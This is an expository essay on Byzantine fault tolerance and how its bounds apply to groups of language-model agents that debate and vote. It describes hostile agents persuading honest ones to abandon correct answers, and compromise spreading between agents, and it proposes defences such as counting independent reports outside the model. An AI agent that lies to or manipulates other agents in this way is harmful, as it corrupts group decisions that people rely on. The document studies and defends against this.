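# Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Language-Model Agents That Can Be Persuaded

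## The Byzantine agreement problem and its one-third bound

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on a decision even when some of them behave arbitrarily. A faulty computer may crash, stay silent, send false messages, coordinate with other faulty ones, or send "yes" to one computer and "no" to another. The problem comes up wherever several machines do the same job so that the failure of one does no harm, as in missile-defence systems, replicated file servers and blockchains. The theory dates from around 1980. Its best-known result is that if the machines cannot sign their messages, the group can guarantee agreement only when fewer than a third of its members are faulty.

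Researchers have recently also put language models into groups, where several copies of a model exchange messages about a question and then vote on the answer. Such a group can contain liars too. Whether the classical bounds can tell us how many liars it can tolerate depends on what those bounds guarantee and under which assumptions.

### Nodes, faults and three conditions

The group has n members, called nodes, and an adversary controls at most f of them. The nodes it controls suffer Byzantine faults, which means they may do anything. The remaining nodes are honest, which means they follow the protocol, the fixed set of rules for sending messages and deciding. The honest nodes don't know in advance which of the others are faulty.

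Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) define the problem by three conditions in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*. Agreement requires that no two honest nodes decide different values. Liveness, which they call termination, requires that every honest node eventually decides. Validity ties the decided value to what the nodes proposed, or to some outside test. Without validity the problem would be trivial, because the nodes could always decide 0 without exchanging messages. It would be just as easy without liveness, because nodes that never decide can't disagree, or without agreement, because each node could immediately decide the value it proposed.

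Validity comes in several strengths, which affect the bounds. Weak validity requires the group to decide a value only when every node is honest and all of them start with that value. Strong validity requires this whenever all the honest nodes start with the same value, whatever the faulty ones do. Blockchains often use external validity, under which the decided value must pass a test that anyone can run, such as checking that the right person signed a transaction. Only external validity refers to anything beyond the nodes' own inputs. If all honest nodes start from the same false belief, the group must adopt it under strong validity.

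The task also has two versions. In broadcast, one sender has a value and all honest nodes must settle on the same value, which validity requires to be the sender's if the sender is honest. In the other version, every node has its own input and the group must agree on one result. This second version can be solved using broadcast, which is the harder part. Each node broadcasts its input in turn, and if every broadcast succeeds, all honest nodes hold the same list of n values and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

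### Three generals and one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, posed the problem for redundant processors that have to synchronise their clocks or agree on a sensor reading. If all the processors work, they can exchange values and take an average. A single faulty processor can prevent agreement by reporting different values to the others, so that each computes a different average. The paper proved that, without signatures, n processors can reach agreement when up to f of them are faulty if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four processors, two faults seven, and three faults ten. Lamport wrote in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault.

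*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name two years later by retelling it as a story. A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order, either "attack" or "retreat". All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

Consider a commander and two lieutenants, where one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "the commander told me to retreat." Lieutenant 1 has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

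Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, can tell that someone is lying but not who, and so must attack again. By symmetry, Lieutenant 2 must follow the commander's direct order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, so agreement fails.

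Pease and colleagues proved that the impossibility holds even with unlimited rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues warn against informal arguments like the one above, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. However, Fischer, Lynch and Merritt gave a short rigorous proof, which Roughgarden (2021) presents as a thought experiment in *Foundations of Blockchains*.

We assume that a correct protocol exists for three nodes, Alice (the sender), Bob and Carol. We install it on six machines, two for each role, and connect them in a ring in the order Alice, Bob, Carol′, Alice′, Bob′, Carol. Alice gets the input 0 and Alice′ gets the input 1. The protocol was designed for three nodes, but it will still run on this ring because each machine has one neighbour in each of the other two roles.

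Alice and Bob receive the same messages as they would if they were the two honest nodes in a group of three and a faulty Carol were simulating the other four machines. Bob must therefore output 0, by validity. The same reasoning applied to Alice′ and Carol′ shows that Carol′ must output 1. But Bob and Carol′ are also neighbours, and they receive the same messages as they would if a faulty Alice were simulating the rest of the ring. Agreement therefore requires them to output the same value, which contradicts their outputs of 0 and 1, so the protocol cannot exist.

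Larger groups reduce to this case. Suppose a protocol let six nodes reach agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then each simulate two of the six nodes. A single traitor among the three would control only two simulated nodes, so the generals could use the protocol to reach agreement, which is impossible with three generals and one traitor. The same argument applies to any group with n ≤ 3f.

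The one-third limit also holds for approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander names. If three generals could do that with one traitor among them, the commander could encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock, and the lieutenants could use the approximate times to reach exact agreement, which is impossible in that case. The limit therefore also applies to groups that try to converge on a number.

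### Why a fourth node is enough

A simple protocol works for four generals and one traitor. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant passes the order it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds.

If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false report, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. Even if the commander sent them three different orders, they relay these truthfully, so all three end up with the same set and the majority rule gives them the same result. If there is no majority, they all default to "retreat".

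To handle more traitors, Lamport and colleagues apply the procedure recursively. Each lieutenant acts as commander in a smaller version of the protocol, designed for one fewer traitor, instead of just relaying the order. With f traitors this takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. One order takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages among seven generals with two traitors, and 3,609 among ten generals with three.

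Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, reduced the number of messages to a polynomial and proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever kind of information the nodes exchange. Civit and colleagues proved that any non-trivial version of the problem needs on the order of f² messages in the worst case, even with weak validity.

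### Quorums

Practical systems mostly get their one-third bound from a different argument, about overlapping sets of votes. A quorum is a set of matching votes large enough for a protocol to accept a decision. With n = 7 nodes, of which at most f = 2 are faulty, a quorum needs 5 votes. Two quorums contain 10 votes, and there are only 7 nodes, so at least 3 nodes are in both. At most 2 of those 3 are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest node does not vote for two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions cannot both collect 5 votes.

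Why 5? The faulty nodes may refuse to vote at all, in which case only 5 voters remain, and a quorum of 6 would let two silent nodes block the group forever. A quorum of 4 is too small, since two sets of 4 may share just one node, and that node may be faulty. In general, liveness requires a quorum of at most n − f, and agreement requires that two quorums share at least f + 1 nodes. Two sets of n − f nodes are certain to share only n − 2f. Setting n − 2f ≥ f + 1 gives n ≥ 3f + 1, the bound from the story of the generals. Adding one node to a group of 3f makes all the difference:

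| Nodes (n) | Faulty (f) | Largest quorum that faulty nodes cannot block | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Honest nodes certain to be in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Pease and colleagues already used this idea in their 1980 paper. Their general algorithm looks for sets of more than (n + f)/2 nodes that back the same value, because any two such sets share more than f members.

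Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned this arithmetic into a working file server. Several copies of the server, called replicas, have to carry out the clients' requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, proposes the order and the others, the backups, check it. With seven replicas, at most two of them faulty, a request goes through these steps:

1. A client sends its request to the primary. The primary gives it a sequence number, say 12, and announces the assignment to the six backups (the "pre-prepare" phase).
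2. Each backup that has not already accepted a different request as number 12 tells all the others that it accepts this one ("prepare"). A replica that holds the primary's announcement and four matching acceptances has evidence of a quorum of 5.
3. That replica then sends a "commit" message to the rest. Once it has 5 matching commits, its own included, and has finished all lower-numbered requests, it executes number 12 and replies to the client.
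4. The client accepts a result when three replicas have returned the same one. At most two are faulty, so at least one of the three is honest.

A lying primary may try to assign number 12 to two different requests. Each request would need the backing of 5 replicas, and the two sets would share at least one honest replica. The protocol forbids that replica from accepting both requests, so the attempt fails. The commit phase extends this protection to cases where the backups replace a failed primary. The new primary collects reports from a quorum, which shares at least one honest replica with the quorum that prepared request 12, and that replica reports what the group had settled.

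Both guarantees depend on the honest replica in the overlap and assume that it follows its rules whatever messages it receives. Castro and Liskov also require replicas to be deterministic, so the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Their replicated file server ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), they tested groups of four and seven replicas, which ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than unreplicated systems in production use. These slowdowns are small enough to make the protection practical for conventional software.

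### What signatures and timing change

The three-generals argument depends on a traitor who can misreport what someone else said, which digital signatures prevent. A signature is a tag on a message that only its owner can produce and that everyone can check. If the commander signs the orders, a treacherous Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the two compare messages, see that the signed orders conflict, and both follow the default order. In the six-machine proof, the faulty node can no longer simulate the rest of the ring, because it would have to forge signatures.

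A traitor can still exploit timing. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives an example with two rounds in which the commander is the only traitor. The commander stays silent in round one, then sends a signed order to a single lieutenant in round two. That lieutenant obeys the order but has no round left in which to tell the others, so they never learn of it.

Dolev and Strong's remedy is to require one more signature each round. In round k, a node accepts an order only if it carries the signatures of k different nodes, starting with the commander's. A node that accepts an order adds its own signature and sends the order to all the other nodes. The protocol runs for f + 1 rounds, so an order that arrives in the last round needs f + 1 signatures. At least one of these belongs to an honest node, which has already sent the order to everyone else. The protocol works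 for any number of faulty nodes, even n − 1. It needs a synchronous network, one with a known upper limit on message delay, because otherwise "round k" has no fixed meaning.

Agreement on the nodes' own inputs is harder than broadcast, even with signatures. Civit and colleagues show that strong validity then requires n > 2f, an honest majority. Suppose there are four nodes, two of which might be faulty. Two start with 0 and two with 1, and all four follow the protocol. The nodes with 0 cannot rule out that the other two are faulty and lying about having started with 1. In that case all the honest nodes started with 0, so strong validity requires them to decide 0. The nodes with 1 decide 1 by the same reasoning. Signatures cannot prevent this disagreement because no node has forged a message.

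An honest majority is also enough. Every node broadcasts its signed input, and all honest nodes obtain the same list. If the honest nodes all started with the same value, that value has the majority on the list. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives faster protocols for the same case, n = 2f + 1, that finish in 10 rounds on average against an adversary that chooses in advance which nodes to corrupt.

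Signatures allow unlimited fault tolerance only under certain assumptions. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, list "any number of faults" for signed messages in a synchronous network, but add that the strong form of validity relies on a distinguished sender having signed the initial values, which brings the problem close to broadcast again. Tolerance also depends on the clients. Some protocols survive 99% faulty nodes, while some theorems set the limit at 50%, and Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, trace this apparent conflict to assumptions about whether clients are always online and whether they send messages themselves, among others. A client who only reads the outcome afterwards cannot check in which round a message arrived, and so has no defence against a faulty majority.

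Real networks rarely guarantee delivery within a known time limit, and an attacker can often delay messages more easily than take over a machine. Dwork and colleagues therefore studied partial synchrony. In one version, messages may take arbitrarily long until some unknown moment, after which a known limit holds. In this model signatures no longer improve the bound, so agreement again requires n ≥ 3f + 1.

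Decentralized Thoughts' *On the Impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n=3f in Partial Synchrony* (2019) combines a faulty group with slow messages between two honest groups. Six nodes, up to two of them faulty, are split into pairs A, B and C. If C falls silent, A and B must still be able to decide, since C may have crashed for good. Likewise, B and C must be able to decide without A. Now suppose B is faulty and messages between A and C are very slow. B behaves towards A as if it had started with 0, and towards C as if it had started with 1. A, which started with 0, therefore decides 0, and C, which started with 1, decides 1. Again B has forged nothing. It has signed two different accounts with its own keys, and A and C cannot compare them before they decide. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) proves more generally that under partial synchrony with n ≤ 3f, the only solvable versions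 of validity are trivial ones, where some fixed answer is always allowed.

Dwork and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without even an eventual limit on message delays, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node may crash, let alone lie. Castro and Liskov work within this constraint with a system in which agreement never depends on timing, but liveness holds only if message delays do not keep growing indefinitely.

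| Network | Signatures | Task | Nodes needed | Faults that 7 nodes tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | No | Broadcast, or agreement on own inputs | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Synchronous | Yes | Broadcast | n > f | 6 |
| Synchronous | Yes | Agreement on own inputs, strong validity | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Partially synchronous | Yes or no | Agreement on own inputs | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Asynchronous, deterministic protocol | Yes or no | Agreement on own inputs | None suffices | 0 |

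### Language-model agents and the stages of debate

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a likely continuation of it. A language-model agent combines such a model with standing instructions and software that passes it incoming messages and acts on what it writes. The agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) are about as simple as such agents can be. Each one is a copy of a small Llama model. Its instructions state that several agents must agree on an integer between 0 and 50 and that some of them may be malicious. In every round, the software shows it the number it currently holds and the others' latest proposals, and it replies with a new number. The trained model and its instructions together determine how the agent gets from the messages to its reply, and no programmer has written that rule down.

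Multi-agent debate applies the same arrangement to questions with a right answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the procedure and reports better results than single-model methods on six reasoning and factual knowledge tasks, including choosing good chess moves. The procedure only requires sending text to a model and reading its reply.

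A debate has three stages: propose, discuss and aggregate. First, each agent answers the question on its own and writes out its reasoning. The software then shows every agent the others' answers, and over several rounds each agent looks for flaws in the others' reasoning and refines its own response (summarised in *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, 2025). Last, an aggregation rule turns the final answers into one group answer. The rule may be a majority vote or a quorum. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses quorum systems in which agents inspect a proposed change to a computer system, such as wider access rights for an account, and the change goes ahead if enough of them sign it.

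Much of this maps onto the classical problem. The proposals are the nodes' inputs, the discussion is the exchange of messages, and the aggregation rule is the decision. Debate is easier in one respect. If a trustworthy coordinating program copies every message to all agents, a hostile agent cannot tell two agents different things, which is the trick that defeated the three generals. If two of seven agents are hostile and the five honest ones all start with the correct answer, a majority vote on the proposals gives that answer by five to two.

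The correspondence breaks down at the discussion stage. In the algorithm of Pease and colleagues, an honest node's input is fixed, and the message rounds are meant to get that value onto every node's list unaltered. Message rounds in a debate exist so that agents can change their answers. Anand and Pappas make the related point that the theorem concerns whether a correct algorithm exists. When n ≥ 3f + 1, some set of rules brings the honest nodes to agreement, but the proof does not imply that an agent with a given prompt will follow such rules.

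## What counts as an honest node when nodes can be persuaded

Apart from its assumptions about networks and signatures, the classical guarantee rests on three premises:

1. The cap: at most f nodes deviate from the prescribed algorithm, and n ≥ 3f + 1.
2. Obedience: every other node carries out the algorithm, whatever messages it receives.
3. The proof: someone has proved that the algorithm brings the obedient nodes to agreement whenever the cap holds.

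The requirement that honest nodes obey the algorithm is easy to overlook, because no message can persuade a conventional program to abandon its instructions. Lamport and colleagues write: "The loyal generals will all do what the algorithm says they should." The proof by Pease and colleagues requires an honest processor to relay exactly what it heard. The processor need not be right, so one with a broken sensor still counts as honest if it reports the sensor's reading faithfully.

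Agents in a debate get a looser instruction to read the others' answers and converge. Whether they satisfy the premises depends on what we mean by "honest", and under each of the two obvious meanings, one of the premises fails.

### Obeying the rules versus staying correct

Suppose an agent is honest if it obeys the message rules by sending one message per round, in the right format, that truthfully reports its current answer. He and Yu use "honest" this way, and call a wrong judgment by such an agent an epistemic fault. An agent that changes its answer after reading a clever lie has broken no rule, so its error need not violate either the cap on dishonest agents or the assumption that honest agents follow the rules.

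We lack a proof that nodes that can be persuaded will reach agreement. Such a proof requires knowing what each node does with every set of messages it might receive. We know this for a node that follows a majority rule, which turns "attack, attack, retreat" into "attack". If a node is instead told to consider the others' reasoning, its decision may depend on the order of the messages, their wording and how confident they sound. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees are for deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear how they carry over to models whose responses depend on prompts and are partly random.

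Randomness alone doesn't rule out proofs. The protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* have running-time guarantees that hold only on average, but these can still be proven because the protocols' designers know the probabilities involved. Nobody has a comparable description of how a prompted model responds to everything an adversary could write.

There are two ways to try to make the proof apply again. One is to put a proven algorithm into the prompt, but as Anand and Pappas point out, the proof doesn't imply that the model will follow the algorithm. The other is to have ordinary software run the protocol and use the model only to supply a starting answer. This satisfies all three premises, but it removes the discussion, so the agents can no longer correct each other.

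Now suppose instead that an honest agent is one that stays correct. If a question has one right answer, agents that all hold it agree already, so the proof has little left to do. The trouble moves to the cap. The number of deviants now includes the liars and every agent they manage to convert, and the cap has to hold against anything the liars might send. We therefore need

liars + the most honest agents that any set of hostile messages could convert ≤ f.

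The second term is zero for conventional nodes, but for language-model agents it depends on how persuasive the adversary's arguments are. In the worst case, one liar converts every other agent.

Operators of conventional systems also assume a value of f, but they have some grounds for it. Taking over a second server usually requires a second break-in, so an attacker's resources limit the number of faults. That limit is weaker for agents that can be persuaded, because a persuasive message takes the same effort to write whether one agent reads it or nine do.

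### Lying, mistaken, persuaded and silent agents

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to bring wrong answers into the classical framework by widening the definition of a Byzantine agent. They call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in some round. They divide these agents into adversarial ones, which don't follow the protocol, and faulty ones, which follow it but give wrong answers because of limited ability, internal errors or uncertainty. They call every agent that isn't adversarial "honest", including the faulty ones, and they call honest agents that aren't faulty "reliable".

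The division separates lying agents from mistaken ones, which matters because discussion can help a mistaken agent. Lee and colleagues call faulty agents "temporary" Byzantine agents for this reason. But discussion can also make a reliable agent faulty by persuading it, so the Byzantine set can grow while the protocol runs. Lee and colleagues' analysis limits how many Byzantine neighbours each agent has. By their definition, that limit must also cover agents that become faulty during the discussion, so it is partly a claim about how the discussion turns out.

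The number of wrong agents varies from question to question, even before any discussion. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to groups of seven agents: four running a stronger model, two running a weaker one, and one adversary. They counted the two weaker agents and the adversary as Byzantine and set the limit at 3. Before discussion, the stronger agents had about 80% of their answers correct and the weaker ones about 25%. An average problem therefore started with about 3.3 wrong agents: 0.8 of the four stronger ones, 1.5 of the two weaker ones, and the adversary. Many of the problems exceed the limit if we count agents as faulty by their answers rather than by which model they run.

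This difficulty can disappear with more capable models. In a test on problems from the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries, and all four started with the correct answer on every problem. Any honest agent that ended with a wrong answer must therefore have changed its answer.

A silent agent sends nothing. It may have crashed, run out of time or declined to answer, or an adversary may want to stall the group. Classical protocols handle silence with a default. In the four-processor procedure of Pease and colleagues, a processor that misses an expected message picks a value at random and proceeds as if it had received it. Lamport and colleagues use "retreat" and explicitly assume that nodes can detect a missing message. Silence mainly threatens liveness. With seven agents and a quorum of five, three silent agents can block every decision,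 but they can't make the group accept a wrong answer.

These kinds of failure are not equally expensive to tolerate. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, use an earlier theorem that puts a price on each. It concerns nodes that hold numbers and repeatedly discard extreme values and average the rest, until they are close together. Let a be the number of nodes that may tell different nodes different things, s the number that send the same wrong value to everyone, and b the number whose failure is obvious to all. The group then needs

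n > 3a + 2s + b.

To tolerate each additional faulty agent, a system therefore needs three more nodes if the agent is a liar with private channels to the others, two if it is mistaken or persuaded and tells everyone the same thing, and one if it is detectably silent.

| Agent | Follows the message rules | First answer | Last answer | Category in Lee and colleagues | Cost in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
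| Lying | No | Whatever suits the adversary | Whatever suits the adversary | Adversarial | 3, or 2 if everyone sees the same message |
| Mistaken | Yes | Wrong | Wrong, unless others correct it | Faulty | 2 |
| Persuaded | Yes | Correct | Wrong | Reliable at first, then faulty | 2 |
| Silent | Sends nothing | None | None | No separate category | 1, if everyone can detect it |

The formula assumes that the remaining nodes run the averaging algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee anything for language-model agents. But it suggests that treating every persuaded agent as a full Byzantine fault is somewhat pessimistic.

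### Seven agents and ten agents

Suppose seven agents, two of them liars, are asked a question whose correct answer is A. Two of the five honest agents mistakenly answer B on their own, and the liars also say B, so B leads by four votes to three. If the agents then follow the majority, the three correct ones switch and the group answers B unanimously.

This doesn't violate the classical theorem. With n = 7 and f = 2, the group satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1, and it has reached agreement. Strong validity would have required A only if all five honest agents had started with A, and just three did. Yet the liars decided the outcome, since A would have won three to two without them.

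Lamport and colleagues anticipated this case and did not consider it a problem. They argue that a few traitors can affect a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That argument is reasonable when generals are deciding whether to attack, but it fails for a question of fact, where B is wrong however many honest agents believe it.

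Persuasion produces the same four-to-three result in a different way. Suppose all five honest agents start with A, and the two liars convert two of them before the vote. Because the honest agents started out unanimous this time, strong validity required the group to choose A, so the result violates a condition that a correct protocol would have guaranteed. The theorem is still true, but it didn't apply because the agents weren't running an algorithm that anyone had proved correct.

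| Honest agents starting with A | Honest agents starting with B | Liars voting B | Converts from A to B | Final vote, A to B | Does strong validity require A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 to 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 to 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 to 3 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 to 4 | No |

In a simple majority vote, the correct answer is certain to win only if liars, honest agents who are mistaken, and honest agents who have been persuaded of a wrong answer together make up less than half of the group. In a group of seven, that means at most three agents. If two are liars, only one honest agent can be wrong, whether through its own mistake or through persuasion.

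We could also keep the one-third bound and count every convert as a fault. A group of ten agents tolerates three faults, since 10 = 3 × 3 + 1. If the adversary controls one agent, the group can tolerate two converts among the nine honest agents. A third convert would make four faults, which would require 13 agents. The formula above allows three converts, because one liar counts as 3 and three converts count as 6, for a total of 9, which is less than 10.

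Whether a margin of two conversions is enough depends on how likely each honest agent is to convert. If each of the nine honest agents independently had a 10% chance of converting, at most two would convert in about 95% of discussions. At a 20% chance this falls to 74%, and at 30% to 46%. Adding agents increases the share of honest agents that can convert without exceeding the margin, but only up to a limit. With one liar, that share is 2 in 9 for a group of ten and 32 in 99 for a group of a hundred, and it never reaches a third. The percentages also assume that agents convert independently, which is optimistic when they are copies of one model and all read the same message.

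### When changing one's mind is safe

Honest agents should sometimes change their answers, as honest nodes do in classical Byzantine fault tolerance. Suppose there are four generals, and a treacherous commander sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third. The third lieutenant hears from both colleagues that the order was to attack, so it follows the majority and gives up "retreat". If it had stuck to its original order, the lieutenants would not have agreed.

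The lieutenant's change of mind is safe because enough independent reports support it. Castro and Liskov's clients likewise wait for f + 1 matching replies, so that at least one comes from an honest replica. We can apply the same rule to agents, letting one adopt a new answer only when at least f + 1 other agents report holding it, or three agents when f = 2.

Liars acting alone can't defeat this rule. Suppose all honest agents start with A and up to f liars promote B. The first honest agent to switch to B would need reports of B from f + 1 agents. At most f of these are liars, so another honest agent must already have held B, which contradicts the assumption that this agent was the first to switch. So no honest agent ever switches, however good the liars' arguments are and however many rounds they have.

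The proof needs a few conditions that software usually meets and that free conversation doesn't:

- Each agent counts once. A liar that can post under three names supplies three reports.
- Only first-hand reports count. If a liar writes that agents 3, 4 and 5 have all come round to B, this is still one report.
- Answers must be comparable, so that the software can tell whether two reports match.
- The model can't waive the rule. A program outside the model has to count the reports and reject changes with too little support, because a model that merely has the rule in its prompt might be argued out of it.

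The rule protects honest agents that start out unanimous, but it doesn't protect correct agents when liars and mistaken agents report the same wrong answer. In the seven-agent example, the three correct agents see four reports of B and need only three to switch. The rule guarantees that at least one honest agent holds the new answer, but that agent may be wrong.

Raising the threshold helps with this. If up to m honest agents may be mistaken, a correct agent that requires f + m + 1 matching reports is safe from the initial wrong answers. But mistaken agents can be corrected only if there are enough correct agents to meet the same threshold. There are n − f − m correct agents, so this requires n ≥ 2(f + m) + 1. With seven agents, this again allows at most three wrong ones in total.

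The rule also doesn't ensure that a divided group will agree. Suppose again that f = 2, with three honest agents holding A and two holding B, and that the liars side with the smaller camp. The three agents in the larger camp see four reports for the other answer, and the two in the smaller camp see three. If all five switch at once, three agents now hold B and two hold A, and the liars can repeat this every round by siding with whichever camp is smaller. A complete protocol needs further rules to prevent this, and a proof that they work.

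A more basic drawback is that the rule counts reports and ignores the reasons behind them. If one honest agent finds the right answer and the other four miss it, its argument can't change their minds, however good it is. People set up debates partly because one agent might notice what all the others overlooked. But a group that lets a single good argument win has to be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which the f + 1 rule doesn't require.

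### Faults that spread during the run

So far the set of faulty nodes has been fixed from the start, which makes it seem that the classical theory never considered persuasion. Chu (2026) takes this view in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, arguing that Byzantine fault tolerance does not apply to networks of language-model agents because it assumes deterministic, verifiable agents and a fixed, known number of faults, while in these networks compromise can spread.

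The objection is too broad, because researchers have studied changing sets of faults for decades. An adaptive adversary chooses which nodes to corrupt while the protocol runs, based on what it has seen so far. The protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* tolerate as many faults against such an adversary as against one that must choose in advance, and only the average running time rises, to 16 rounds. The adversary still can't corrupt more than f nodes in total.

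Mobile faults can also leave one node and infect another. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, modelled them on computer viruses. They allow up to a constant fraction of the machines to be infected in any one round, and every machine may be infected over time. But they assume that the system can detect infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones.

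Later work, starting with a model that Garay proposed in 1994, applied the idea to Byzantine agreement. At most f intruders each occupy one node and can move between rounds. (The literature calls them "mobile agents", but they have nothing to do with language models.) When an intruder leaves, the node goes back to running the correct algorithm from protected memory, but its stored data may still be what the intruder wrote there. Such a node is called "cured", somewhat optimistically. The number of nodes needed depends on what a cured node knows and does:

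| Model | Behaviour of a cured node | Nodes needed | Intruders that 10 nodes tolerate at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman and colleagues | Knows its condition; intruders move only along with messages | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Garay | Knows its condition and can stay silent for a round | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 2 |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Doesn't know, and sends everyone the same message, based on corrupted data | n ≥ 5f + 1 | 1 |
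| Sasaki and colleagues | Doesn't know, and may still send messages that the intruder prepared | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 1 |

Garay's algorithm needed n > 6f, and Banu and colleagues later lowered this to n > 4f. When *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement* (Bonnet, Défago and colleagues, 2014) compared the models, nobody knew whether n > 4f could be improved. *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World* (Pan and Potop-Butucaru) now gives 4f + 1 nodes as the minimum for Garay's model.

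The last three rows follow from the formula. Each round has f occupied nodes, which add 3 each to the total, and up to f cured ones. If the cured nodes are silent, they add 1 each, so the total is 4f. If each cured node sends everyone the same wrong message, they add 2 each, which gives 5f. If they still behave like occupied nodes, they add 3 each, which gives 6f. The formula is for approximate agreement, but the bounds for exact agreement are the same.

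The model of Bonnet and colleagues comes closest to persuasion, because a cured node there follows every rule while working from a belief that the adversary planted. Their impossibility proof shows how much damage this does. Take five nodes and one intruder, and compare three runs:

- In one run, nodes 3, 4 and 5 are correct and start with 0. The intruder alternates between nodes 1 and 2. The node it occupies acts as if it had started with 1, and so does the node it has just left, because of the data planted there. By validity, nodes 3 and 4 must decide 0.
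- In the mirror-image run, nodes 1, 2 and 5 are correct and start with 1, while the intruder alternates between nodes 3 and 4 and makes both look like nodes that started with 0. Nodes 1 and 2 must decide 1.
- In the last run, the intruder stays on node 5. Nodes 1 and 2 are correct and start with 1, and nodes 3 and 4 are correct and start with 0. Node 5 behaves towards each pair as it would in the run where that pair is correct.

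Each pair sees exactly what it saw before, so nodes 1 and 2 decide 1, nodes 3 and 4 decide 0, and agreement fails. One intruder has the same effect as two because a node keeps misleading the others for a round after the intruder leaves.

The bounds for mobile faults, such as the requirement of 5f + 1 agents, can't simply be applied to debates, even if mobile faults imitate persuasion this well. The two differ in several ways, most importantly in that mobile faults are limited in number. An intruder has to leave one node before it can occupy another, so in any round at most f nodes are occupied and at most f are cured. A liar can convert another agent without giving up those it has already converted, and the converts may start to argue for the wrong answer themselves. Even in the model of Buhrman and colleagues, where faults travel with messages as a virus would, the number of faults does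 not grow.

Recovery also differs. A cured node soon receives correct messages from the others and rebuilds its data. A persuaded agent's model and instructions may be intact, but the argument that persuaded it remains in the text it reads in every later round. To imitate a cured node's recovery, the software would have to delete the argument and ask the agent the question again.

A persuaded agent also has no warning that something has gone wrong. This matters in classical models too, where *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2023) proves that a form of broadcast is impossible under mobile faults unless nodes get extra information about when they were infected.

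The mobile models also require at least one node to stay uncorrupted for a long time. The algorithms of Pan and Potop-Butucaru need one node to remain correct for 3n rounds, which is 21 rounds for seven nodes, while Lee and colleagues ran their discussions for six rounds.

A result from Pan and Potop-Butucaru carries over more readily to debates. They give each node a tamper-proof counter that stops it from sending different messages to different nodes. This lowers the number of nodes required from 4f + 1 to 3f + 1 in Garay's model, and from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 in the model of Buhrman and colleagues. A trusted coordinator that shows every agent the same transcript would serve the same purpose, but it would not stop the agents from believing what they read in it.

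Chu is therefore wrong that a changing set of faults puts a system beyond the classical theory, but right to worry about the number of faults. All these models let the adversary choose its victims, and some let it reach every node eventually, but none lets the number of faults at one time grow without limit. Chu's survey describes an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread from one agent to more than a million others by relay, which would exceed any useful cap on faults. For agents that argue with each other, a cap on how many are converted must be justified separately, either by measuring how often agents give in or by using a rule like the f + 1 threshold, which makes some conversions impossible.

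## When honest agents certify a false answer

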